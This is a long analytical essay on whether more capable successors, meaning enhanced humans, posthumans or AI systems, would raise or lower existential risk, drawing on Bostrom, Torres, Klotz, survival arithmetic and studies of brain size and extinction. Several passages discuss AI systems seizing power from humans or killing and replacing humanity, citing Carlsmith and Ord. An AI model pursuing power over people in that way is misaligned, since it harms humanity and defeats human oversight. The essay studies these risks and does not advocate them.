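# Do more capable successors raise or lower the existential risk from technology?

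## What the question asks and whose survival is at stake

Existential risk is the chance of an event that would end the intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. This definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), and the most widely used later definitions are variations on it. By his account, humans probably faced no significant existential risk before the middle of the twentieth century, apart from the rare asteroid or comet large enough to destroy the species. Since then they have built nuclear weapons and learned to alter viruses. Beings more capable than present humans may one day run civilisation, and writers disagree about whether this would raise or lower the danger from technology.

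A laboratory accident that Bostrom described shows why the answer is hard to guess. Australian researchers trying to design a contraceptive virus for mice, for pest control, modified mousepox and produced a strain that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The strain does not affect humans, but Bostrom reported a suspicion that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier, and the researchers soon published their work openly. The same sort of genetic knowledge also leads to better cures and vaccines, which makes it dual use, and Bostrom saw no guarantee that defence would always keep pace with attack. A more intelligent species could make better vaccines than we can, but also deadlier pathogens.

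The argument from the record is that because intelligence has already given our species several ways to destroy itself, more intelligence would produce more of these dangers, or worse ones. The argument from management is that more capable beings are better at finding dangers, heading them off and recovering from them, so greater capability protects a civilisation more than it endangers it.

### The terms, and the arithmetic of survival

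A self-made threat is a danger of extinction that exists only because of a species' own technology. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, lists thermonuclear war, climate change, engineered pandemics, ecological collapse and misaligned superintelligence (an AI system far beyond human ability whose goals conflict with ours). An asteroid is a natural threat, but the technology behind self-made threats may be the only defence against it. Bostrom thought that people who saw an asteroid coming in time could probably divert it with a rocket carrying a nuclear bomb.

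Risk in this sense depends on what people know at the time. Bostrom dates the first man-made existential risk to the first atomic bomb test, when there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but he still counts the test because the people who had to decide could not yet rule the disaster out and could act only on their best estimate.

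Capability is the ability to reach goals in many domains, including the invention of new technology. It is broader than intelligence, which Carlsmith (2021) uses in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* to mean a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and remembering. Carlsmith stresses that humans apply these abilities with the help of inherited culture and technology, and that a single human with no education or tools would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. A species can therefore become far more capable while its brains stay much as they were, as humans did in the roughly 10,000 years between the first farms and the first nuclear weapons.

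Risk management covers finding threats, preventing them, containing them and recovering from them. Klotz describes general intelligence as a "meta-capability", an ability that helps its owner acquire others, and says its benefits include anticipating and responding to threats that nobody has met before. Managing existential threats depends mostly on that foresight. People learned to handle epidemics and industrial accidents by suffering them and then changing their habits, but Bostrom points out that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe in that way.

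The yearly risk is the probability that an existential catastrophe happens in a given year, if none has happened before. To last two years, a civilisation has to get through the first year and then the second, so its chance is (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the yearly risks. Over n years the chance of survival is

S(n) = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

The yearly chances of survival can be multiplied even if the years are not independent, because each yearly risk already assumes survival up to that point. Suppose the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 and never changes. The chance of lasting a century is then 0.999 to the hundredth power, about 90%, and the chance of lasting a thousand years is about 37%. Any constant yearly risk, however small, eventually brings the chance of survival towards zero. A civilisation that hopes to last indefinitely therefore needs its yearly risk to keep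 falling fast enough to hold that chance above zero. Successors would change the yearly risks from the year they take over, and creating them also carries a one-time danger, the transition risk.

### Three kinds of successor

A successor is any being that takes over the power to steer civilisation from present humans. Enhanced humans are the successors most like us. Bostrom expected genetic engineering would soon let parents choose genes that correlate with intellectual capacity, health and long life. People born this way would still have human parents, bodies and upbringings.

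Posthumans are further off. Bostrom uses the word for highly enhanced beings that people now alive, or their descendants, might become. They would live much longer than we do and have much greater mental and physical capacities. One route to becoming posthuman is uploading, the transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer that reproduces the brain's processes. Bostrom supposed that an upload would keep the original person's memories, skills and values, and could then make itself faster and smarter.

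AI systems, in contrast, need not have a human ancestor. Carlsmith describes AI systems that could take power from humans. These systems outperform the best people at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, strategy, engineering or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans using a model of the world that is accurate enough to represent what gaining power over humans would bring. No single system has to rule for AI systems to be successors in this sense. Carlsmith compares the situation to that of chimpanzees, which have lost out to humans even though no one person or institution governs the Earth.

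The boundaries between the kinds of successor are loose. An upload that makes thousands of copies of itself, for example, descends from a human being but runs as software. Some people want the boundaries to blur. Tech Policy Press' *Digital eugenics and the extinction of humanity* reports that the columnist Ross Douthat, in an interview with the investor Peter Thiel, said a number of people deeply involved in AI see it as a way to create a successor species or to merge mind and machine.

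### Risk to whom

The term "existential risk" does not specify who is at risk. Here, those at risk could be present humans, their successors, or Earth-originating intelligence as a whole, which includes both.

Even "present humans" needs some care, because a species can outlive everyone now in it. *‘Humanity’*, a philosophical paper on the word, contrasts the dictionary sense, all living human beings taken together, with the scientific sense of "human", which covers every member of the genus *Homo*. Bostrom noted that if a good future is one that contains as many as possible of the people now alive, then even a smooth transition to a posthuman world eighty years on would be an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would have died before it came. The exceptions he gave were a breakthrough in life extension or the wide use of cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival. He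 called the underlying problem of value profound and left it unresolved.

Salon (2023) distinguishes two kinds of extinction. *Homo sapiens* undergoes terminal extinction when it dies out, and final extinction when it dies out and leaves no successor. If posthumans outlived the last of us, our extinction would be terminal but not final.

Suppose that AI systems kill everyone and replace humanity within the next hundred years, then last for a billion years. The yearly risk for present humans is 1 in the year of the takeover, so their survival product falls to zero and stays there.

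For the successors, the same history is one of very successful risk management. A civilisation with a constant yearly risk of extinction must keep that risk to about 7 in 10 billion to have even odds of lasting a billion years. Bostrom gives an estimate that a body at least a kilometre across hits the Earth every half a million years or so, or about 2,000 times in a billion years. Most of these impacts would be too small to threaten extinction, but the successors would have had to deflect the rest or live somewhere else. They would also have had to survive every weapon and accident of their own making.

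For Earth-originating intelligence as a whole, the outcome depends on what the systems do with the time. Intelligence has not died out, but if the systems spend a billion years on something worthless, that might still count as the loss of nearly everything intelligent life could have achieved.

### The dispute over definitions

In this case, Bostrom's definition conflicts with the plainer one, on which an existential risk is a risk of human extinction. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, gives a detailed version. Someone uploads a mind, which copies itself into a large population that thinks much faster than humans. The copies work their way up to superintelligence. But they share the convictions of the original mind, which belonged to a religious extremist, so they destroy humanity. They then colonise the cosmos, enjoy enormous economic growth and live happily.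 Intelligent life from Earth has not ended, and on a transhumanist view (transhumanists favour using technology to move beyond human biology) it has lost none of its potential. So no existential catastrophe has occurred by Bostrom's definition, but one has by the plainer definition, since every human being is dead.

Torres also imagined the reverse case. Over millions of years, humans evolve into a new species that is wiser, healthier and kinder. It invents technologies that could destroy the universe, along with ways to ensure that nobody ever uses them to do so. *Homo sapiens* no longer exists, so this is a catastrophe if extinction is the test. It is not one under Bostrom's definition, and Torres thought that verdict was right.

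Bostrom counted the destruction of humanity by machines as an existential risk. His 2002 list of ways Earth-originating intelligent life might go extinct includes a badly programmed superintelligence that turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematical problem. The case is oddly placed, because the superintelligence would survive. It fits better among what he called shrieks, futures in which some form of posthumanity arises but realises only a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable. That category shows why the calculator future is bad, but it applies to Torres's flourishing extremists only if we add that a future founded on the killing of humanity is undesirable for that reason. The definition leaves that value judgement to the reader.

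Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and Ord's "humanity" includes any new kinds of moral agents to which we give rise. Carlsmith accepts that losing power to AI systems would do much less damage to the future if those systems could be expected to use it well. He is concerned about a loss of power that nobody intended. He writes that sharing power with AI systems may turn out to be the right course, but that people should choose it knowingly and on purpose. This condition concerns how successors come to power, which a definition based only on outcomes does not address. A billion years of machine civilisation might look the same from the inside whether humans had welcomed it or had it forced on them.

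The loss is also hard to quantify. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the options, including measuring lost potential or lost expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures weighted by their probability. Carlsmith notes the awkward result that, under the second measure, merely learning that the universe is much smaller than people had thought could count as an existential catastrophe, because the expected value of the future would drop.

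Cremer and Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that such puzzles arise because the field has mixed the study of extinction with one particular vision of a good future. They observe that Bostrom's original definition of existential risk is not concerned with humans as such. Their example, which mirrors the one about AI systems, is a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for another billion years without major technological progress. Nobody goes extinct, yet on their reading of Bostrom this is an existential disaster, because humanity never reaches technological maturity. Their reading is fair, since Bostrom's 2002 paper has a category, "crunches", for futures in which human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity. Cremer and Kemp suspect that few people would put such a future in the same class as nuclear annihilation.

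Cremer and Kemp also object to vaguer definitions. Ord leaves "potential" open and proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then reflect at length on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell which events threaten our potential without first having some idea of what it is. They credit Bostrom with stating his transhumanist values openly, since readers can then reject them. They propose separating the study of how likely extinction and global catastrophe are from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) likewise treats human extinction and existential risk as closely related but distinct terms.

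The separation is useful, but counting extinctions is not enough either. If AI systems kept humans alive but powerless forever, there would be no extinction, yet most people would call it a disaster. Torres proposed defining the threatened group as the current population or any future population that we care about. This definition gives the intuitive answer in both of the cases above, but only because it lets our preferences decide, and we disagree about which successors to care about. A decade later, in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) returned to the question of whether extinction caused by a misaligned superintelligence would be bad, and why.

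The dispute does establish that a claim about successors and existential risk must specify whose survival is at stake. The claim that more capable successors would lower the risk can be true for the successors but false for the people they replace. History, biology and mathematical models can help us judge how likely each group is to survive. Whether the survival of one makes up for the loss of the other is a question of value, which we could not answer even if we knew every yearly risk in the formula.

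## The argument from the record of self-made threats

Hardly anyone disputes that humans have invented new ways for their species to die out. The argument from the record uses this fact to make a forecast about beings more capable than we are. Two writers have set out the reasoning most fully, one by counting threats and the other by asking what sort of trait intelligence is.

### Verdoux's count

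*Transhumanism, Progress and the Future* (Verdoux 2009) takes the count from Bostrom's 2002 paper. Verdoux is a pen name of Phil Torres, who gave a short version of the argument in *Rational Capitulationism* (Torres 2009) and called the longer one "my recent paper".

Verdoux counts 23 categories of existential risk in Bostrom's list. Most come from technologies that already exist or that people expect within a few decades, such as engineered pathogens, hostile AI and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). Four are open entries for "something unforeseen". Verdoux finds only one or two categories before 1945, chiefly the impact of an asteroid or comet. That makes a 12- to 23-fold increase over the century Verdoux considers, from 1945 to 2045. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects a revolution in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to culminate by 2045.

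Verdoux then moves from the number of risks to the probability of disaster. Verdoux writes that it is reasonable to assume that more kinds of risk make a disaster more likely, although this is not necessarily so. For further support, Verdoux lists four estimates, by President Kennedy, the philosopher John Leslie, Bostrom and the astronomer Martin Rees, and sees a clear upward trend in them.

Verdoux makes an inductive and a deductive argument from this material. The inductive argument is that the number and probability of existential risks have risen in the past and will keep rising. The deductive argument is that the gravest of these risks come mostly from genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which are developing exponentially, so the gravest risks are growing exponentially too. Verdoux also speculates about an "existential risk singularity", a point at which new risks appear so fast that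 they virtually guarantee the end of our species or of its posthuman descendants.

The deductive argument is invalid because a danger that comes from a technology need not grow as fast as the technology does. A city that doubles its buildings, for example, need not double its fire deaths if it also installs sprinklers. A probability also cannot grow exponentially for long, because it cannot exceed 100%. A yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 that doubled every decade would reach that ceiling within a century. Torres concedes in a footnote that defensive technologies might grow exactly as fast as the risks, and admits to having looked only at the causes of danger. The inductive argument remains, but it depends on the accuracy of the count and the estimates behind it.

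### Klotz's paradox

In a preprint from August 2026, Klotz makes a biological version of the argument. He describes an "existential risk paradox": general intelligence seems to be the only biological strategy that creates threats to the survival of the species that has it. *Homo sapiens* took about 290,000 years to reach agriculture, but much less time to get from there to nuclear weapons. Klotz takes this as a sign that self-made threats are a rapid and predictable consequence of intelligence.

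He proposes dual use as the mechanism. For example, the abstract reasoning that gave us quantum physics also gave us nuclear arsenals. He holds that every major capability general intelligence confers is dual use in this way. He calls the link between benefit and danger structural, meaning that it follows from what general intelligence is and would appear in any being that had it.

Most writers on the dangers of AI worry about misalignment, but Klotz thinks that even a well-aligned artificial general intelligence, an AI system with abilities as broad as a human's, would have the dangers that come with intelligence. Such a system could change the world in ways it could not predict, and it might develop dangerous technologies much faster than humans did. Klotz considers the objection that engineers might build a system with the benefits of intelligence but not the danger. He replies that nobody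 understands intelligence well enough to separate the two, so the burden of proof lies with the builders.

### The argument in six steps

Verdoux supplies the history and Klotz the mechanism. Together they make one argument:

1. Before modern technology, the yearly risk of human extinction came from nature and was very low.
2. Technology has since added new threats, and so has raised the total risk.
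3. Human intelligence is the cause of that technology.
4. The link is structural, because any powerful general ability can serve destruction as well as protection.
5. Successors will have more of this ability than we have.
6. Therefore successors will face a higher existential risk than we do.

We can grant that successors will have more ability, since the question is about successors who do. The other steps need evidence.

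### How low natural risk was

The best evidence on natural risk is the age of our species. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, assume that a species faces a constant extinction rate μ, so that its chance of lasting t years is

P(survive t years) = e^(−μt)

They then ask which values of μ are compatible with *Homo sapiens* having survived for at least 200,000 years. If the rate had been 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 the chance is about one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower than that too. If they count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the rate that gives a one-in-ten chance falls to 1 in 870,000.

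This method covers natural hazards that nobody has thought of, because any of them could have killed our ancestors. It does not cover hazards that our ancestors never faced or that have become worse since. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports the risk researcher Seth Baum's caution that the bound ignores how natural threats interact with the fragilities of modern civilisation. Modern travel could spread a natural disease that would once have stayed local, for example. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept this, and use the bound to work out how much modern conditions would have to have raised the risk. If natural disease now had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, modern conditions must have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 on the tightest bound, so most of the danger would come from human activity.

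Survival is awkward evidence, however, because only survivors can examine it. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* points out that observers can only ever find that their own species has survived so far. The past might have been very dangerous and our ancestors very lucky. The term "anthropic shadow" refers to the histories that nobody could have lived to observe. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post by a critic of the idea, explains that the less likely humans were to survive a certain kind of catastrophe, the more a count of past cases will understate the risk. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates this effect with a toy model and defines an "anthropic overconfidence parameter".

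Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their bound against this effect. They supposed that a species must pass some further step, such as language or science, before it can study its own past. If extinction struck once every 1,000 years on average and the step took a million years on average, almost no lineage would get through. The few that did would have taken about 1,000 years, so they would look back on a much shorter past than ours. When the step happens by chance at a constant rate, the correction loosens the bounds by less than a factor of two, however low that rate is.

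The bias becomes severe only if the step almost never happens early. The three researchers find that implausible, partly because some African communities were making artwork and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. The bound is also consistent with the extinction rates of other mammals, which the selection effect barely influences.

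Thomas (2024) goes further in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, arguing that the shadow does not bias estimates from the historical record. One consideration in favor of this view, which philosophers dispute, is that our existence is some evidence that the past was safe, because a more dangerous past would have made it less likely that anyone would be here to ask the question. Even if the shadow is real, it does not clearly help the argument from the record. It would mean that both the decades since 1945 and the natural background were more dangerous than our survival suggests, and a higher natural background would make the increase from natural to technological risk smaller.

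### Whether a longer list means a greater risk

A longer list of threats does not mean a larger total risk. Suppose that each of 23 threats has a one in a million chance of ending humanity in a given year. Together they come to about 23 in a million, less than a quarter of the risk from a single threat with a 1 in 10,000 chance.

The count also depends on how finely one divides the list. Verdoux allows nature one or two categories, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give frequencies for six natural hazards: asteroids, supervolcanoes, flood basalts (vast outpourings of lava), supernovae, gamma-ray bursts and the collapse of the vacuum, in which space itself would change to a lower-energy state. Going from six to 23 is a roughly fourfold increase, compared with at least a twelvefold increase in Verdoux's count. All six hazards existed before anyone knew of them, so the natural list grew because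 science improved. The same may be true of some modern entries. Bostrom, in *The Future of Humanity*, remarks that people conceived of many of the gravest risks only in recent decades.

Verdoux's 23 categories also differ in kind. The four open entries for "something unforeseen" could have appeared on a list from any century. Some of the technologies did not yet exist in 2009. Human life continues in the "crunches", so Verdoux is wrong to treat the whole list as ways for intelligent life to end.

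A count of threats can also miss a growing danger. Torres distinguishes types of risk from tokens, the particular instances of a type. The number of types might stay the same while the tokens multiply. Engineered pathogens, for instance, remain one type, but ÓhÉigeartaigh describes how advances in biology lower the cost, expertise and equipment needed to make one, so the number of groups able to do it could grow.

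A rough calculation by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues about a single threat gives a better reason to think that technology has raised the total risk. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would lead to human extinction, through the cold and famine that follow when smoke blocks the sun. Using the lower of Kennedy's odds, the risk of extinction that year was about 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest natural rate that the record allows and more than 250 times the tightest bound. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, and Kennedy's odds were a politician's judgement about an event that did not happen. Still, anyone who believes that technology has added nothing to the natural risk has to hold that at least one of these numbers is far too high, and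 that the estimates for every other self-made threat are far too high as well.

### Why the estimates form no trend

The four estimates that Verdoux lists concern different events over different periods. Kennedy's was about a nuclear war, which most of humanity might survive. Leslie estimated the chance that humanity will fail to survive the next five centuries, and Bostrom the chance of an existential disaster this century, which need not mean extinction. Bostrom reports Rees as saying that "we" have no better than even odds of surviving the century. In Verdoux's version, "intelligent life" may not survive, which would be a different claim if AI systems outlived us.

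The table compares these with two other estimates that ÓhÉigeartaigh reports, one from a 2008 survey of experts on global catastrophic risk and one by Toby Ord. The last column spreads each probability evenly over its period.

| Estimate | Event | Period | Probability | Equivalent yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | nuclear war | the missile crisis of 1962 | 33–50% | does not apply |
| Leslie (1996) | humanity does not survive | 500 years | 30% | 1 in 1,400 |
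| Bostrom (2002) | existential disaster | this century | at least 25% | at least 1 in 350 |
| Rees (2003) | we do not survive | this century | at least 50% | at least 1 in 145 |
| Expert survey (2008) | human extinction | until 2100 | 19% | 1 in 440 |
| Ord (2020) | existential catastrophe | next 100 years | about 17% | 1 in 550 |

Leslie's figure is higher than Bostrom's, but it covers five times as many years, so it does not imply a higher risk per year. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that calculations of the value of reducing existential risk commonly make the related mistake of focusing on cumulative risk when risk per period is what matters.

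Even on a common scale, these numbers could not show a trend in the danger. A trend requires measurements of the same quantity at different dates, but Leslie, Bostrom and Rees wrote within seven years of one another about roughly the same stretch of future, and their estimates differ because their opinions do. If we read the table as a series, the yearly risk would rise from 1996 to 2003 and then fall until 2020, but that would not be good evidence that the world became safer after 2003.

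The estimated levels of risk also call for caution. Bostrom suspects a publication bias, since people who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them. He also notes that Leslie relied partly on the Doomsday argument, which reasons from our position among all the humans who will ever be born. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) uses a version of the same argument to put the yearly risk of global catastrophe above 0.2%, or about 18% over a century. That is close to Ord's figure, but the Doomsday argument does not examine particular technologies, so the agreement does not show that technology is the source of the danger. Ord offers his numbers as a guide to the right order of magnitude. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, critics consider his figures for engineered pandemics and climate change too high.

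Ord puts the chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI at one in ten, which is more than half of his total risk estimate. That is a risk from the transition to powerful AI, and it is little evidence about the yearly risk that successors would face afterwards. The same is true of a 2024 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. If these researchers are right to worry, present humans have good reason to fear powerful AI, but an AI civilisation that survived us could still be very good at avoiding its own destruction.

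### One species and eighty years

Humans are the only species known to have created threats to its own existence. Klotz says that if this pattern generalises, general intelligence systematically undermines itself, but a single case cannot show that the pattern generalises. He accepts that 300,000 years is a short record, that the comparison with other species suffers from survivorship bias, and that the analogy between biological and artificial intelligence is imperfect. He also grants that humans pass on knowledge through culture, which might let a species learn to manage the threats it creates.

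The single case is also incomplete, because our species has produced the means of its extinction but has not gone extinct. We can infer little about the yearly risk from its survival since 1945. Under the survival formula, a constant yearly risk of about 2.8% would give a one in ten chance of surviving the 81 years to 2026. By the looser standard that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply to natural risk, the record therefore rules out only yearly risks above roughly 1 in 35. The true figure could be 400 times the highest natural rate compatible with the fossils, or hardly above the natural rate. Narrowing that range requires studying the threats themselves.

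The record contains one rise in existential risk, from a low natural level to a present level that is probably higher but uncertain. We would need to know the risk at several levels of capability to say that it keeps rising with capability, let alone that the rise accelerates.

### Other causes than intelligence

The timing of self-made threats is a problem for the claim that intelligence causes them. People have had much the same brains for most of the last 300,000 years but posed no danger to the survival of their species until the twentieth century. Intelligence was necessary for nuclear weapons, but something else must explain why these weapons appeared when they did.

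One possible cause of humanity's self-made threats is the number of people and the connections between them. Bostrom estimates that there were about 4 million humans when all of them were hunter-gatherers, and over 6 billion when he wrote. Economic growth allowed the population to increase, cities to form and labour to specialise, and dense populations of skilled workers innovate much faster. A successor population might be smarter than ours but much smaller, and the human record would then be a poor guide to its rate of invention.

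Competition between states is another possible explanation. Bostrom says that a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agent at the top, could overcome problems such as wars and arms races. He adds that a singleton might increase other risks, because no outside competitor would remain to force a failing policy to change. If rivalry explains most of the danger, the risk to successors would depend heavily on how many of them held power and how well they got along.

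ÓhÉigeartaigh also describes a debate about capitalism. Some scholars trace the ecological crisis to the pursuit of economic growth, while the economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue that in the long run growth makes a society richer and better able to spend on its safety.

Differences between countries support these rival explanations. All human societies have intelligence, but most countries have no nuclear warheads, and the United States and Russia hold about 89% of the world's total, according to the counts ÓhÉigeartaigh gives.

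A defender of the argument could reply that the relevant cause is capability in the broad sense, not intelligence alone. This fits the timing, since humans' broad capability has soared in the last few centuries. But broad capability also includes the ability to foresee and prevent disasters, so more capable successors would be better at managing risks as well as at inventing things. We cannot learn from the history of invention alone which of these abilities will matter more.

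### What dual use can and cannot show

Klotz overstates the structural link when he extends it to every major capability. Astronomers have worked out the paths of 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre across, and ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the resulting chance of such an impact in the coming century as 1 in 120,000. Knowing those paths is almost purely protective, whereas a rocket that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could in principle also push one towards it. Some capabilities are therefore much more dangerous than others, and successors might choose which to develop first.

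A weaker version is hard to deny: many powerful technologies are dual-use, so beings with more of them will have more ways to destroy themselves. But Verdoux calls benefit and danger "twin siblings" and says that if the potential of one use increases, so does that of the other. If that is right, more capability brings both more danger and more protection, and the overall risk might not change. One of Verdoux's own examples is Kurzweil's "blue goo", microscopic police robots that would stop "grey goo", runaway robots that consume the living world as they copy themselves. Verdoux objects that if the police robots worked, we would be about as safe as we were before anyone invented grey goo. That is a fair complaint about calling the outcome progress, but it means the risk would stay about the same.

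The argument from dual use to rising risk also requires the premise that protection lags behind threats. Klotz claims that humans have so far created existential threats faster than ways to mitigate them, but this is a claim about the history of one species and doesn't follow from dual use.

Verdoux bases his case for a structural gap on the limits of foresight. A being with general intelligence can change its surroundings in ways whose effects it cannot fully predict. He notes that one early argument for petrol cars over electric and steam ones was that they would reduce pollution by clearing horse manure from city streets. Engineers added lead to petrol to stop engines knocking, and farmers sprayed the pesticide DDT, without intending the harm that followed. Verdoux therefore regards the unforeseen as probably the most worrying category on the list.

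None of these mistakes came near to ending humanity, but they do show people gaining power faster than foresight. Greater intelligence would increase both, and the argument from the record works only if it increases power more. Neither Klotz nor Verdoux gives a reason to expect that of every intelligent being, and Klotz's definition of intelligence makes such a reason harder to give. He treats intelligence as a judgement about how a system behaves in its situation, and says its value can be assessed only relative to situations. If so, the danger that comes with intelligence should also vary with the situation, and what happened to industrial states in the twentieth century need not happen to beings who live under quite different conditions.

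The record still supports the claim that technology has added threats of extinction and has probably raised the total risk well above its natural level. More capable beings would probably discover further threats, but it does not follow that their net risk would be higher than ours. The history up to now is consistent both with risk that climbs without end as capability grows and with risk that climbs for a time and then falls. Verdoux thought that the technologies needed to create posthumans would make self-destruction more likely, but favoured creating them anyway on the grounds that every alternative would be more dangerous.

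## Evidence from other species and from the search for other civilisations

A single species is a weak basis for a forecast about all intelligent beings. No other species on Earth has human-like general intelligence, but biologists can study how long species without it have lasted and whether cleverer birds and mammals survive better than others. Astronomers have looked for other civilisations and so far found none.

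### How long lineages last

Klotz proposes judging biological strategies by persistence, or how long a lineage lasts before dying out, because this does not favour clever species in advance. By that standard humans do badly. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as the roughly 300,000 years of *Homo sapiens*. Sharks have lasted more than 400 million years, and cyanobacteria, the microbes that put oxygen into the air, about three billion. None of these has general intelligence. Klotz rightly concludes that a lineage can be extraordinarily successful without it, and he suspects that it might be a handicap.

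The comparison is between whole lineages and a single species. The figure of 450 million years for horseshoe crabs covers several related genera, in which many species have appeared and gone extinct. If a chain of related species counts as one survivor, our own unbroken chain of ancestors should count too, and it goes back just as far. A single horseshoe crab species is far younger than that.

The list also contains only lineages that lasted. Klotz admits this bias, but answers that some lineages without general intelligence have reached a great age, while no generally intelligent lineage has. However, no generally intelligent lineage has existed long enough to do so. A fair test would start with many lineages of the same age, some with general intelligence and some without, and compare what share of each group survived a given period. Nobody can run that test with one intelligent species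 whose survival is still uncertain. Klotz says that another 100 million years of human survival would only begin to count as meaningful evidence.

Klotz's most extreme example is a group of sulphur bacteria that barely changed over about 2.3 billion years. They live in conditions so stable that natural selection keeps favouring the same traits. Klotz infers that stability is a more reliable route to persistence than constant innovation. That may be true, but a civilisation that invents things changes its own surroundings and cannot take that route, so we can learn little from the bacteria about its chances of survival.

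### Mass extinctions as a test of intelligence

Klotz also treats mass extinctions as natural experiments. The asteroid impact of 66 million years ago and its aftermath killed about 76% of all species. The survivors tended to be small, eat many kinds of food, and live in burrows or in water. The mammals that survived were small nocturnal insect-eaters with modest brains, and mammals' brains grew only afterwards, as they moved into niches the dinosaurs had left empty. The extinction of 252 million years ago killed about 81% of marine species, and again small, unspecialised animals did best. Klotz concludes that intelligence gives no advantage in a catastrophe on this scale.

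The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Klotz reports that analyses of which animals survived do not include cognitive complexity as a variable, and he considers its absence significant. But a study that omits a variable cannot show that it has no effect. His examples of complex animals that perished even include ammonites, shelled relatives of the squid, which he counts as complex because of how they regulated their buoyancy, a trait unrelated to thinking.

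A larger problem is that no animal in these extinctions could have foreseen the danger, stored food for a dark year or built a shelter. Klotz calls this a fair point, but replies that nobody has yet tested that level of intelligence under those conditions. The traits that helped groups of related species survive give a hint of how it might do. A wide geographic range helped most consistently, and a varied diet helped too. Humans have both, largely because they can make clothes, boats and farms, but they are also large animals that need a lot of food, which counts against them.

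### Brain size and survival

Biologists have studied smaller differences in intelligence much more directly. According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, the benefits of a large brain outweigh its drawbacks because it lets an animal respond flexibly to trouble. Sol, Székely and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Big-brained birds survive better in nature*, using published death rates for adult birds in 303 wild populations of 224 species. Species with large brains for their body size had lower death rates, after allowing for region and kinship between species. The researchers estimated brain size from close relatives for 40 species, but their conclusions held without those species. Death rates vary widely among birds. According to Harvard's *big brains better for birds* (2007), half of all spruce grouse die in an average year, compared with about 10% of cockatoos.

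Minias and Podlaszczuk (2017), in *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds*, also found that species with larger brains for their body size tended to live longer, using data on 384 bird species. These are correlations, and some other trait could explain them. A guppy experiment, reported in *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, comes closer to showing a cause. Researchers exposed fish from lines bred for large or small brains to predators. The large-brained females survived 13.5% longer on average, but brain size made no difference to the males.

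A species can do worse even as its members live longer, if they have fewer offspring. Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016), in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, mention a breeding experiment in which large-brained guppies had 19% fewer offspring than small-brained ones. For their own study, they scored 474 mammal species from 0 to 4 by their status on the Red List, the international register of threatened species. They then used path analysis, which separates a trait's direct effect from its effects through other traits.

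Across the mammals sampled, brain size affected vulnerability to extinction only indirectly. Species with larger brains for their body size had longer pregnancies and weaned their young later, and slow breeders were more at risk. Only primates also showed a direct link between larger brains and greater risk.

Klotz cites this result as direct evidence that intelligence may endanger a lineage, but the danger depends on the kind of threat. Among the 228 species that people hunt or otherwise exploit, slower breeders were at greater risk, probably because they cannot quickly replace the adults that hunters take. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues found no significant link in the 40 species that suffer from habitat loss without exploitation, though the sample is small. Not every kind of successor would reproduce slowly, either. Enhanced humans might still have long pregnancies and slow childhoods,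 but AI systems can be copied.

### Why the studies disagree

Other studies suggest that species with larger brains are less likely to go extinct. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, when the climate was changing quickly and humans were spreading across the world. It measured brain size by the volume of the skull cavity.

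In a simple regression, the survivors' brains were 83% larger than those of extinct animals of similar size. The gap fell to 53% after the researchers allowed for differences between the main orders of mammals, and to 14% after they corrected for the whole family tree. Most of the raw gap reflects which branches lost species. The small-brained orders included the giant sloths, the armour-plated relatives of armadillos and the giant marsupials, which lived largely in South America and Australia, where the extinctions were worst. The remaining 14% gap is statistically significant, but body mass mattered more. Adding brain size to a model that already included body mass and kinship raised its R², a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1, from 0.81 to 0.84.

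Stanford reported that the researcher Eric Abelson studied several hundred living mammal species and found that those with relatively large brains were more likely to be endangered. UT Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* reports that Abelson later found the opposite among extinct carnivores over the previous 40 million years. For most species, a brain twice as large went with considerably lower odds of extinction, though it made little difference to the largest tenth. Abelson attributes the reversal to humans changing what drives species extinct.

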